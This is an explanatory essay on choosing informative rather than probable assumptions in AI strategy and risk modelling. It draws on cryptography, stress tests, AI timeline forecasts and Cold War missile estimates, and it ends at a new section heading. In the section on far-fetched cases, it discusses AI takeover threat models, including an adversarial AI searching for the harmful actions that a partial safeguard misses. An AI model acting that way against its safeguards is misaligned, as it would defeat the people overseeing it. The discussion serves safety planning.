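# Choosing informative rather than probable assumptions in AI strategy modeling

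## What does it mean to choose an assumption because it is informative?

An informative assumption is one that an analyst chooses for what people can learn from it, regardless of how likely it is. Such assumptions are common in fields where researchers can't run experiments on the events they study. Nuclear war planners, wargame designers, climate researchers and people who study AI takeover (AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes) all rely on them. In ordinary forecasting, by contrast, the forecaster assumes whatever looks most likely and asks what would follow.

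A cryptographer who designs a way for two people to exchange private messages assumes that an eavesdropper reads everything they send, though hardly any cryptographer believes this about an ordinary message. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, which sorts the reasons AI safety researchers have for pessimistic assumptions, considers the complaint that this is unrealistic and gives the cryptographer's answer. If a method keeps messages private under total interception, it also keeps them private when the eavesdropper catches half the traffic, or none. If no such method exists, the cryptographer has learned that privacy needs another safeguard that keeps people from reading the traffic at all. Both results are useful however many eavesdroppers there really are.

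Internet engineers wrote the same assumption into official guidance. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) assumes, very pessimistically, that the attacker has "nearly complete control" of the channel and can read any packet and delete, alter or forge packets without detection. It also assumes, fairly optimistically, that the computers at both ends have not been compromised, because protecting a conversation is extraordinarily difficult once an attacker controls one of them.

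### Models, scenarios, forecasts and conditional claims

A model is a simplified description that is definite enough to work out consequences from. Epstein (2008) points out in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, but its assumptions are hidden and nobody has checked them for consistency. Writing the model down lets other people see the assumptions and change them.

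A parameter is an input whose value the modeller sets, and a parameter regime is a range of values within which the model behaves in one characteristic way. In the simplest epidemic models, the main parameter is the number of people each infected person infects. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and this number is 0.8, those 100 people infect 80 others, who infect 64, and the outbreak dies out after about 500 cases. If the number is 1.25, the 100 infect 125, and by the tenth round there are about 930 new cases per round. Values below 1 form one regime, in which the outbreak fades, and values above 1 form another, in which it grows, at least while most people can still catch the disease. By choosing a value above or below 1, the modeller settles much of the answer before running the model.

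A scenario is a course of events that analysts describe and study, whether or not they present it as likely. Climate science has a narrower official definition. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as plausible and internally consistent, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. Some forecasts are easy to grade. A weather model that produces one every six hours for five years gives more than 7,000 forecasts to compare with the actual weather. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) call such tasks "weather-like". They contrast them with "climate-like" tasks, where the event is far in the future or happens only once, so no such record can build up.

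A conditional claim has the form "if A holds, then B follows". It carries no information about how likely A is, and surprisingly little about how likely B is. The probability of B has two parts:

P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose A has a probability of 5%, and careful analysis shows that B would follow from A nine times in ten. The probability that A happens and B follows is then 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. B's overall probability also depends on how often B happens without A, which the analysis never examined. So even if the analysis is excellent, B's overall probability could still be anything from 4.5% to 99.5%.

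The phrase "most likely" causes trouble of its own. Suppose a mechanic estimates how long a repair will take:

| Days | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

The mode, the single most likely value, is two days. The median, which splits the probability evenly, is four days, with a 45% chance that the repair finishes sooner and a 45% chance that it takes longer. The two differ because the distribution has a long tail of slow repairs. By the mechanic's estimates, a customer who plans around the mode has a 65% chance of waiting longer than planned. Estimates of when a new technology will arrive often have this shape, so a story set in the most likely year may describe an earlier arrival than its writer expects.

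### Four reasons for assuming something unlikely

The fullest early defence of the practice comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long worked for the US military. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) argued that most policy models cannot predict, because nobody can test them against events, and that analysts should treat each run as an experiment on the assumptions. Since nobody can run every plausible model, Bankes advised looking for critical cases, including worst cases, cases where spending makes a difference and cases that distinguish between competing models. Ease of analysis is probably the most common reason for choosing an assumption, though Bankes does not list it.

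A case is tractable when it is simple enough to solve, simulate or reason through with the means at hand. The epidemic arithmetic above, for example, treats all patients as equally infectious, which is false but simplifies the calculation. Epstein calls good models of this sort "fruitfully wrong", and generations of students have learned about thresholds and herd immunity from the classic epidemic equations. A tractable case can show that a mechanism is able to produce a certain behaviour. As Bankes notes, a single plausible model can be enough to refute a common-sense argument that something could never happen. But a tractable case cannot establish how large the effect is in the world, or whether it persists once the simplification is removed. Modelers may also be drawn to whatever questions the model happens to suit, which Bankes likened to hunting for a lost coin only under the lamp.

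An unlikely case may instead be informative because rival theories disagree about it. In 1919 astronomers measured starlight passing close to the Sun during a total eclipse because Einstein's theory of gravity implied about twice as much bending there as Newton's did. The rarity of eclipses did not weaken the conclusion, since both theories were supposed to hold at all times. But the astronomers could check the predictions against a photograph. A strategist who finds that two theories of deterrence disagree only in some unusual kind of crisis usually has no such crisis to observe. The strategist has learned where the theories differ and what evidence would be worth collecting, but not which theory is right.

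A bounding case is an assumption at the edge of what analysts think possible or plausible, such as the cryptographer's assumption of total interception. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) sets out the logic in three steps: condition X favours policy A; X is a boundary on the real situation; and any departure from X in reality favours A even more. In one of its examples, on spare parts for the US Air Force, the standard models treated part failures as more predictable than decades of data showed them to be. If a supply system built to respond quickly beats one built on prediction even in those models, it should win by more in reality, where failures are harder to predict. The model can establish only the first step. The other two are claims about the world and need support from outside the model.

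Which results carry over to other cases depends on whether the analyst has chosen the favorable or the unfavorable extreme. In JANUS, an Army combat simulation that Hodges discusses, conditions were more favorable to new weapons than in real combat because the weapons always worked as advertised. A weapon that fails in JANUS is therefore a poor buy, but success there is no reason to buy it. The cryptographer assumes the unfavorable extreme, total interception, so success carries over to milder cases but failure does not.

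Calling a case the "worst" also presupposes a list of what could happen. The mathematician John D. Cook gives the example of a formula that computes sines with a worst-case error below 10⁻⁸ within the range it was built for, but with unlimited error outside it. Cryptographers have met the same problem. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages by which two parties confirm each other's identity. They assumed an intruder on every communication path. Five years later Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, described a stronger enemy who may also be a legitimate user of the system. Gavin Lowe showed in 1995 that the protocol fails against that enemy. When a user called Alice opens a conversation with a dishonest user, Charlie, he can exploit it to pose as Alice to someone else. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic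 protocols, I*, recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed", since the 1978 paper had never claimed to cover dishonest insiders. Needham had a point, because the original assumption was extreme about where an intruder could be but did not address whether a legitimate user could be dishonest.

When a scenario has several variables, it may be unclear which direction is worse. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, tests large banks each year against a hypothetical recession. In this year's scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, all of which plainly hurt banks. The effect of interest rates is less clear. According to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026), rates fell less in this year's scenario than in last year's, which reduced the banks' paper gains on securities but helped to raise their projected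 interest income. Such opposing effects make it hard to satisfy Hodges's third step, that every departure from the boundary pushes the same way.

Worst-case assumptions can also get in the way of a solution. A researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on them warned, in a comment on the essay about worst-case thinking, that they usually make a problem much harder and can make it impossible, when a milder assumption grounded in evidence might have led to a solution that generalises quite far. An analyst who fails to solve the worst case then learns little about less extreme cases.

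The remaining reason is leverage, which is how much a given effort changes the outcome if a particular scenario comes true. If the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as safety research advances, a small advance raises that chance about 25 times as much when it is at 50% as when it is at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely therefore has a reason to study worlds worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it is nearly certain has a reason to study better ones. Deciding where to work also requires a probability for the scenario, because high leverage in a very unlikely world may be worth little.

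When someone objects that a case is far-fetched, *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* recommends a different reply for each reason for assuming the worst, and often the right reply is to agree and carry on. But an analyst who expects disaster because of an intelligent opponent should disagree, and defend that expectation as a belief about probability. If one possible action in a million would be disastrous, a process that picks at random will almost never choose it, but an intelligent opponent will look for it. Mary Phuong, whose suggestion the essay reports, separates the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the worlds where they do, which people tend to confuse.

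### How a conditional result becomes a forecast

The central error in using informative assumptions is to read a conditional result as a forecast. Sometimes the reader still sees the assumption but takes the analyst's interest in it as a sign that it is likely. The Federal Reserve tries to prevent this by stating in its announcement that its scenarios are not forecasts. In other cases the assumption drops out as people pass the result along, even if nobody lies or miscalculates. FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* reports that the 32 banks in the 2026 test would absorb nearly $708 billion in losses and could go on lending. That result is for one hypothetical recession with a particular path for unemployment, property prices and interest rates. If someone shortens it to "a severe recession would cost the banks $708 billion", it becomes a claim about severe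 recessions in general. If someone else then shortens that to "banks face $708 billion in losses", it no longer mentions a recession at all.

Thompson and Smith observe that many authors use the same words for a quantity in a simulation and for its real counterpart, so readers cannot always tell which one a term like "household consumption" refers to. They add that presenting a model's output at face value amounts to judging the model's structure perfect. The IPCC declined to make that judgement in its 2013 assessment. It put the chance that the global temperature in 2100 would fall inside the range covering the central 90% of model results at only about two in three. The chance of falling outside that range was therefore about one in three, rather than the one in ten implied by taking the models literally.

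Misjudging a probability is a different mistake from reading a conditional result as a prediction. An economist who expects 10% unemployment and sees 5% has made a poor forecast, which better data might have improved. An economist who works out what 10% unemployment would do to banks has made no such mistake if unemployment stays at 5%. A reader who took that result for a prediction needs to be reminded of the condition, and better data won't supply it. People can also misjudge how probable an assumption is without this affecting the results derived from it. After the revelations of mass surveillance in 2013, an Internet Architecture Board document with Barnes as lead author described an attacker who eavesdrops indiscriminately, based on attacks that others had already verified. Anyone who had thought such interception far-fetched had misjudged its probability, but the cryptographers' results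 about what encryption achieves under interception were as true before 2013 as after.

Informative assumptions suit strategy because the events that matter most are rare and leave little data. As Bankes remarked, nobody can stage World War III several times to settle a modelling dispute. Opponents may also deliberately seek out a case that looks improbable from past experience. And because analysis takes money and time, analysts can study only a few cases, which they often have to choose before anyone can say how likely they are.

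## When is it rational to work on a case you think unlikely?

An analyst with time for only a few cases can rationally choose an unlikely one, because extra work on the most probable cases may achieve little. Suppose a hospital puts the chance of a brief power cut next year at 60% and the chance of a week-long one at 3%. Its batteries already cover brief cuts, so another month of preparation would save perhaps 0.01 lives if one happened. In a week-long cut, the same month of work would save two. Multiplying by the probabilities gives an expected 0.006 lives saved for the brief cut and 0.06 for the long one. The hospital should therefore prepare for the long cut first, even though it is much less likely.

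The hospital has multiplied probability by leverage. In general, let pᵢ be the probability of case i, and let Sᵢ be the chance of a good outcome in that case, which rises with the effort eᵢ that people put into it. The overall chance of a good outcome is

P(good outcome) = p₁ × S₁(e₁) + p₂ × S₂(e₂) + …

A little more effort on case i raises this total by pᵢ times the leverage, which is the slope of Sᵢ. If failure would be worse in some cases than in others, the analyst also has to multiply by the stakes, as the hospital did by counting lives.

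The usual rule of thumb is that effort on a case should be proportional to its probability times its leverage. This is exactly right only if each doubling of effort on a case brings the same gain as the last. If returns diminish faster than this, effort should be spread more evenly, and if they don't diminish at all, it should all go to the case with the highest product. Planners seldom know how fast returns diminish, so proportional shares are a reasonable starting point.

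### Why leverage is highest near even odds

Extra effort usually matters most where things could go either way. To see why, suppose that each unit of progress on a problem multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The chance of success then follows the logistic curve,

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the amount by which progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem. The slope of this curve is S × (1 − S). It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, and falls to about 0.19 at 25% or 75%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The peak is broad. An analyst doesn't have to find the case with exactly even odds, because anything between one in four and three in four keeps at least three quarters of the maximum leverage.

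In Yudkowsky's (2017) dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber, an investor in a drone company, asks Coral, a computer security expert, to advise the company's head, who has given security almost no thought. Amber reasons that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that the odds against success are more like a million to one, and that tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, a gain of 0.0004 percentage points. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%, a gain some 80,000 times as large.

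The logistic curve is a modelling choice, and it leaves out what other people are doing. The researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions also pointed out that if everyone else is working on worlds where catastrophe has a 50% chance, a newcomer should probably choose worlds where it has a 90% chance. Some work, such as training researchers and building organisations, helps in many worlds at once, so it matters less which world the planner had in mind.

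### Conditioning on impact and weighting by impact

A losing card player will sometimes work out which cards could still bring a win, then play as if one of them were coming next. Planners who condition on impact similarly plan as if they were in a world where their effort matters, and ignore the other cases. This is sound for the card player if winning is all they want, because with any other card they lose whatever they do. They have no leverage in those cases, so they can ignore them.

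In policy work, leverage is rarely zero, and the cases that people drop may be much more probable than the ones they keep. Weighting by impact keeps every case and multiplies its probability by the leverage available in it. Suppose a planner rates the public's appetite for AI regulation, x, on a scale from 0 to 10. The probability density falls in a straight line to zero at 10, so it is (10 − x)/50. Leverage is highest in the middle, because any law that passes will be too weak if the appetite is very low, and good laws will pass without the planner's help if it is very high. The planner represents leverage with a logistic density (the slope of a logistic curve) centred on 5 with a scale of 1.5.

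| Appetite for regulation | Share of probability | Share of leverage | Share of probability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36% | 9% | 16% |
| 2–4 | 28% | 24% | 32% |
| 4–6 | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| 6–8 | 12% | 24% | 15% |
| 8–10 | 4% | 9% | 2% |

A planner who considers only leverage would focus on an appetite of 5 and treat appetites of 3 and 7 as equally important. Weighting by probability lowers the target to about 4.2 and makes 3 more than twice as important as 7, because it is more than twice as probable. The difference is greatest at the ends of the scale, where leverage alone implies that the lowest and highest bands should each get 9% of the effort. After weighting, the lowest should get 16% and the highest only 2%.

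The middle band, which covers appetites between 4 and 6, has 20% of the probability and about 35% of the weighted value. A planner who works only on this band therefore ignores nearly two thirds of the good the work could do. There is also an 80% chance that the true appetite lies outside the band.

Conditioning on impact also leaves out what someone gives up by pursuing a long shot. If a card player values a win at $100 and stopping early at $1, the player should resign once the chance of winning drops below 1%. A player who thinks only about the hands that could still win never makes that comparison. People can also misjudge which worlds their work would help in. Suppose a team works only on a world with a 5% chance because it seemed the only one where the work would help. Someone then finds an equally promising approach for a world with a 10% chance. The team should switch, since its work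 would be worth twice as much there, but it may never hear of the new approach if it stopped studying that world years ago.

### How assumptions stack up

Conditioning does the most damage when people do it repeatedly. A planner might assume that AI arrives within five years, that one American company builds it, that the company's staff care about safety, that the government stays out of the way and that today's training methods still apply. Even if each assumption has a 60% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With ten such assumptions, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

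If the five assumptions are independent, the most likely number to hold is three, so the planner should expect about two to fail and ask how the plan would fare then. Some plans would lose only part of their value. Others depend on every assumption. For example, a plan to persuade one company's safety staff fails if a different company gets there first. The 8% figure also depends on how the assumptions are related. If all five tend to be true or false together, because they follow from early arrival, the joint probability could be anywhere up to 60%. A planner who claims this should be able to explain why the assumptions are linked.

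Amber makes this mistake openly in Yudkowsky's dialogue. When Coral's account leaves her no way to win, she suggests assuming that everything Coral has said is false, because she can win only if it is. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely condition, but calls doing it more often "sheer madness", because the conditions multiply until the planner is living in a "private hallucinatory universe". Coral adds that people mostly come up with good plans by facing the actual difficulties, and each convenient assumption lets them skip one.

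Despite Yudkowsky's warning, working on an 8% case could still be the best choice if leverage there were more than about 12 times as high as in the other 92%. But the warning does mean that the planner has to remember that the case is only 8% likely, which is easy to forget when the assumptions were added at different meetings, each for a sensible reason.

### What to say when someone calls the case far-fetched

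*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, lists six reasons for planning around a bad case, and leverage is only one of them. Shlegeris gives answers for the first five, and this report adds the natural answer for the last, on over-optimistic planning.

| Reason for planning around the bad case | Does the analyst expect it? | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
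|---|---|---|
| An opponent is looking for it | Yes | It is an odd action, but something is selecting for odd actions like it. |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Yes | I disagree, so let us argue about what the possibilities are. |
| A solution should work in as many situations as possible | Not necessarily | I agree, but a solution here will probably work everywhere else. |
| Effort makes the most difference there | No | I agree, but this is where my work counts. |
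| Many separate things could go wrong | Not any one of them | It probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing along with the others. |
| People plan too optimistically | More than they would by instinct | Look at how similar projects turned out. |

The first two reasons are the easiest to mix up, and Shlegeris admits confusing them shortly before writing the essay. Both lead the analyst to expect trouble, but they imply different things about partial safeguards. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of the harmful actions open to an AI system. If the system picks actions at random, the danger falls by 90%. If the system is trying to do harm and is good at searching for ways to do it, it will use one of the remaining 10%, and the danger hardly falls.

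Shlegeris applies this to the way developers train AI. A trained system might be an opponent, but the training process is a mechanical search that doesn't aim to produce a dangerous system. If half of the systems that training could produce were safe, the developer would have an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk at that stage therefore depends on how common dangerous systems are, not just on whether any exist. Once a dangerous system is running, though, a single weakness in the safeguards may be enough for it to cause harm.

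The distinction becomes less clear when developers repeat the search many times. If each training run has a 1% chance of producing a system capable of taking over, 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Developers can produce such a system without looking for it if they keep training new ones.

The same arithmetic supports planning for many separate failures. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who joins the team labelling data for an advanced AI and corrupts it. He thinks this is unlikely but guesses that around 100 other scenarios are equally plausible. If each of 100 scenarios had a probability of 0.5% and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%. Showing that the terrorist scenario is improbable therefore doesn't show that the whole group is. The scenario may also represent a larger class. A disgruntled employee, a criminal gang or a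 careless intern could also corrupt the data, and a defence against one may stop several.

Of the reasons to work on an unlikely case, wanting a general solution is the most open to the objection that it makes the problem impossible. Commenters on the essay disagreed about how serious this objection is in machine learning. One argued that worst-case guarantees are usually unattainable there because of the no free lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no learning method predicts better than any other when averaged over every possible environment, so every method does badly in some environment.

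Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that it depends on the goal. No method can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but a method can guarantee low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best of some set of alternatives. For example, suppose someone must predict rain or no rain each day with the help of ten weather forecasters. If an enemy controlled the weather, no method could ensure that most of the predictions were right. But over 1,000 days, a standard method can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most about 34 more than the best forecaster makes, whatever the weather does. Christiano hoped that "don't deliberately kill people" might be a similarly sensible demand to make of an AI in the worst case, though he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether it could be met. He also thought that solving an existing problem, where people can check whether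 they have succeeded, would generally be easier.

A useful test for any worst-case assumption is whether the problem can still be solved under it. If not, the analyst can look for a weaker goal that still matters before giving up the assumption.

### Should people plan for AI to arrive early?

AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Many people who work on AI safety put extra effort into preparing for early arrival, and some have done so even though they thought a later date was more likely. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether the neglect of AI safety was a reason to act as if AI would come soon. If it comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each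 person's contribution counts for more.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has since given a fuller version of the argument. If AI arrives early, people can target their work precisely, because they already know which companies are likely to build it, roughly what methods those companies will use and who will be in government. Nearcasting, which means planning for advanced AI as if it arrived in a world much like today's, rests on the same idea. Greenblatt also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, that most work does more good in dangerous worlds, and that people reason better about concrete, nearby situations than about distant ones.

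There are also advantages if advanced AI arrives later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It points out that money, staff and knowledge can grow during the extra years. The effective altruism community, which provides much of the funding and staff for AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight more years. But governments and other institutions would also have had longer to act, which might leave less for the community to do.

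The note then estimates how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Its two authors separately rated that future 29% and 54% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027. They worried about a few people seizing power if AI came very early, and about authoritarian governments having more influence if it came late. On the higher estimate, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to reduce it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. The authors thought it plausible that experienced researchers who could start at once would meet that condition, but doubted that funders would, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. They had little faith in the numbers, and wrote that the same exercise on another day might have given the opposite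 result.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, and a person who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many of the experts are also very uncertain. Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AI to come early, but his distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which Ord reproduces, has a mode of 2028, a median of 2030, and an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years away to a hundred.

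Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms. The current term, which ends in January 2029, gets 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms 24%. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would mean ignoring 65% of the probability. But the shares alone do not settle how to divide the work, because leverage may differ between terms. The leverages in this table are invented, to show how the rule works:

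| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Product | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% | 3 | 0.84 | 52% |
| Next term (2029–2033) | 35% | 1.5 | 0.525 | 33% |
| The term after that (2033–2037) | 13% | 1 | 0.13 | 8% |
| Later | 24% | 0.5 | 0.12 | 7% |

The current term gets more than half of the effort, although its probability is little more than a quarter. That result depends heavily on the leverage of 3. If leverage in the current term were only 1.5, the same as in the next, the current term's share would drop to about 35% and the next term's would rise to 44%. The two terms should get equal effort when leverage is 1.25 times as high in the current one, since the next term is 1.25 times as probable. People who agree on the timelines could therefore still disagree about how to divide the work because they estimate leverage differently, and better forecasts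 of the timelines would not settle that disagreement.

The table also illustrates Ord's distinction between hedging and betting. Hedging against early arrival means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. Moving from 28% of the effort to 52% would be a fairly strong hedge. Betting on early arrival means acting as if it were going to happen, with little or no effort left for the other rows. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge much more than they do. He suspects that people who work on AI safety already hedge strongly and that some may have slipped into betting, but he is not sure because nobody can see the whole range of their work.

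For individual decisions, the method of calculation can change the answer. The newsletter Multiplier considers someone who could start a job in AI policy in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree, which would make each later year of work 40% more effective. If the person assumes a single arrival date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the options tie, because five years of work after the degree are worth 1.4 ordinary years each, which equals the seven years of ordinary work without it.

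The newsletter then divides the importance of people's decisions about AI by period, using estimates that Greenblatt endorsed: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% afterwards. The degree stops mattering after 2036 in this example, so the comparison covers only the earlier periods. Someone who skips the degree can work through all of them, which hold 60% of the importance. Someone who takes it works only from 2029 to 2036, which holds 45%, but their extra effectiveness raises this to the equivalent of 63%, so taking the degree is slightly better. The newsletter then multiplies each period's importance by leverage, which it sets at 3 before 2029, 1 until 2036 and one third after that. The shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and skipping the degree is now better, by about 87 to 61. The leverage figures come from an internal survey on a slightly different question, and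 the newsletter calls it quite possible that they are "totally wrong".

Ord considers a similar choice and is more favorable to long projects, such as writing a book. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no hurry. Safety work may also be worth more now than later because so few people are doing it, which counts against the book. In some cases, Ord thinks this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. After allowing for both effects, he guesses that an option that takes five to ten years to pay off and would otherwise be someone's best is still their best about half the time.

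Forecasts have changed a lot since Ord wrote in early 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved their median forecasts for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their estimates slightly again in August. Then METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that, unless people deliberately slowed development, AI research would probably be automated by 2027 to the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.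 *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many others who shortened their timelines in the same weeks, and many sceptics who did not.

A superhuman AI researcher is a different milestone from the one in Ord's figures, so the new forecast can't simply replace the 28%. Suppose, though, that an analyst now put 60% on the current term and reduced the other shares in proportion. With the same invented leverages, the current term would deserve about 81% of the effort. Early arrival would then be the most likely case, and the argument for working on it would be mostly about probability rather than leverage.

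### Can plans for early arrival do harm if AI comes late?

So far the calculations have assumed that work aimed at early arrival is at worst wasted if AI comes late. Ord thinks it can also do harm, and gives American export controls on advanced computer chips as an example. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, the controls may help keep China behind. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead. According to Ord, the White House considered this while drafting the controls, but was thinking about shorter timelines.

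Ord also worries about credibility. If people warn that AI will transform the world within a few years and it doesn't, they may be ignored later, when the danger is real. They may also have compromised their values to win over politicians and executives who will have left by then. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord therefore advises people to avoid statements that would discredit them if transformative AI came late, and to be wary of approaches that fit only the present situation.

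Greenblatt agrees that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, but expects less harm from focusing on early arrival. He thinks most work aimed at early arrival would still be fairly useful, and do little damage, if arrival came late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if arrival comes early. He still wants people who focus on early arrival to think about the possible harm, though he doesn't expect it to be large in most cases.

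One critic answered that AI companies already show the danger. On this view, Anthropic and others argue that powerful AI may come soon, that responsible people should therefore be at the front of the field, and that their company should build leading systems, and so they speed up the development that worries them. Another participant replied that these companies exist to build advanced AI and would do so whatever their justification, so the argument about timing doesn't affect what they do. A third pointed out that employees and funders choose whether to support the companies, and that some support them because of this argument.

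The rule can handle such harms if the analyst allows leverage to be negative. Suppose a policy brings a benefit of 3 if AI arrives in the current term and 1 if it arrives in the next, but does harm worth 2 if it arrives any later. With the shares that Ord took from Kokotajlo's distribution, the expected result is 0.84 + 0.35 − 0.26 − 0.48, a gain of 0.45. Someone else might give the four periods 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, which puts the median in January 2037, close to Ord's. The expected result would then be a loss of 0.9. People with these two forecasts would disagree about whether to adopt the policy, even if they agreed about its effects. A planner who conditioned on early arrival would count only the benefit of 3 and leave out the possible harm.

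Ord and Greenblatt are partly talking about different kinds of work. Export controls commit a whole country and change how its rivals behave, so a mistake about timing can be harmful and hard to reverse. A research project on how to monitor AI systems has few such effects, and its results would probably still be useful in 2035. Greenblatt's claim is about most work, so it could be true even if a few large policies did serious harm.

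Greenblatt may also underestimate how useful work aimed at late arrival would be if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that a research programme can be useful even if AI arrives long before anyone finishes it. AI systems could continue the unfinished work, and people could direct them to it instead of relying on the systems' own judgement about what to study. This weakens early arrival as an objection to slow theoretical research. The argument applies much less to projects whose value lies in people and institutions, such as a political movement or a career in government, because an AI could not complete them from notes.

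## What did worst-case assumptions do to nuclear planning?

For much of the Cold War, worst-case assumptions led US intelligence agencies to expect far more Soviet long-range weapons than the Soviet Union built. The same assumptions helped American planners design forces that could survive a surprise attack. The assumptions were a fairly good test of whether American forces were strong enough, but officials often treated them as a description of Soviet plans.

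The historian Raymond Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that analysts believed underestimating the most threatening case could lead to disaster and defeat, whereas overestimating it would only mean buying more protection than needed. They therefore leaned towards the worst case that still seemed plausible. Nobody directly asked whether US policy should prepare for the likeliest threat or the most dangerous one. Garthoff thinks policymakers should have made that choice, but analysts sometimes made it for them by hedging their estimates. A president who read that the Soviet Union might soon have 500 missiles could not tell how much of that number came from evidence and how much was a safety margin. If the Pentagon then added its own margin, the country paid for two margins against the same threat.

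### The bomber and missile gaps

Between 1955 and 1957, US intelligence projected a Soviet fleet of 700–800 heavy bombers, which caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers to refuel other aircraft. In 1954, analysts had also expected the Soviet air force, which had no experience of refuelling in flight, to have 850 tankers by 1959, but it acquired about 70. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* explains that analysts had assumed Soviet planners would want the same kind of fleet as American planners.

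Photographs from U-2 spy planes and a closer study of Soviet aircraft factories had ended the bomber scare by 1958, but by then a "missile gap" had replaced it. In the second half of 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Earlier US estimates had expected the first working Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Analysts now moved the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and predicted a rapid build-up. Garthoff compares their projections with the number of ICBMs that the Soviet Union turned out to have:

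| Date of estimate | Projected Soviet ICBMs | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961, Air Force only | up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The Air Force also expected up to 1,450 by mid-1966, a number that the Soviet Union reached only in 1971.

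Garthoff blames the missile gap on a lack of information as well as worst-case assumptions. But the Army and Navy gave much lower and more accurate figures at the time. When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long period in 1958–59, the CIA, Army and Navy thought the engineers had run into problems, while the Air Force concluded that the Soviet Union was already deploying the missiles. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary that January, set out to measure the gap, which had been a major issue in the presidential campaign. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls that it took three or four weeks to find that the gap was in America's favour. The United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

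### Estimates that were too low

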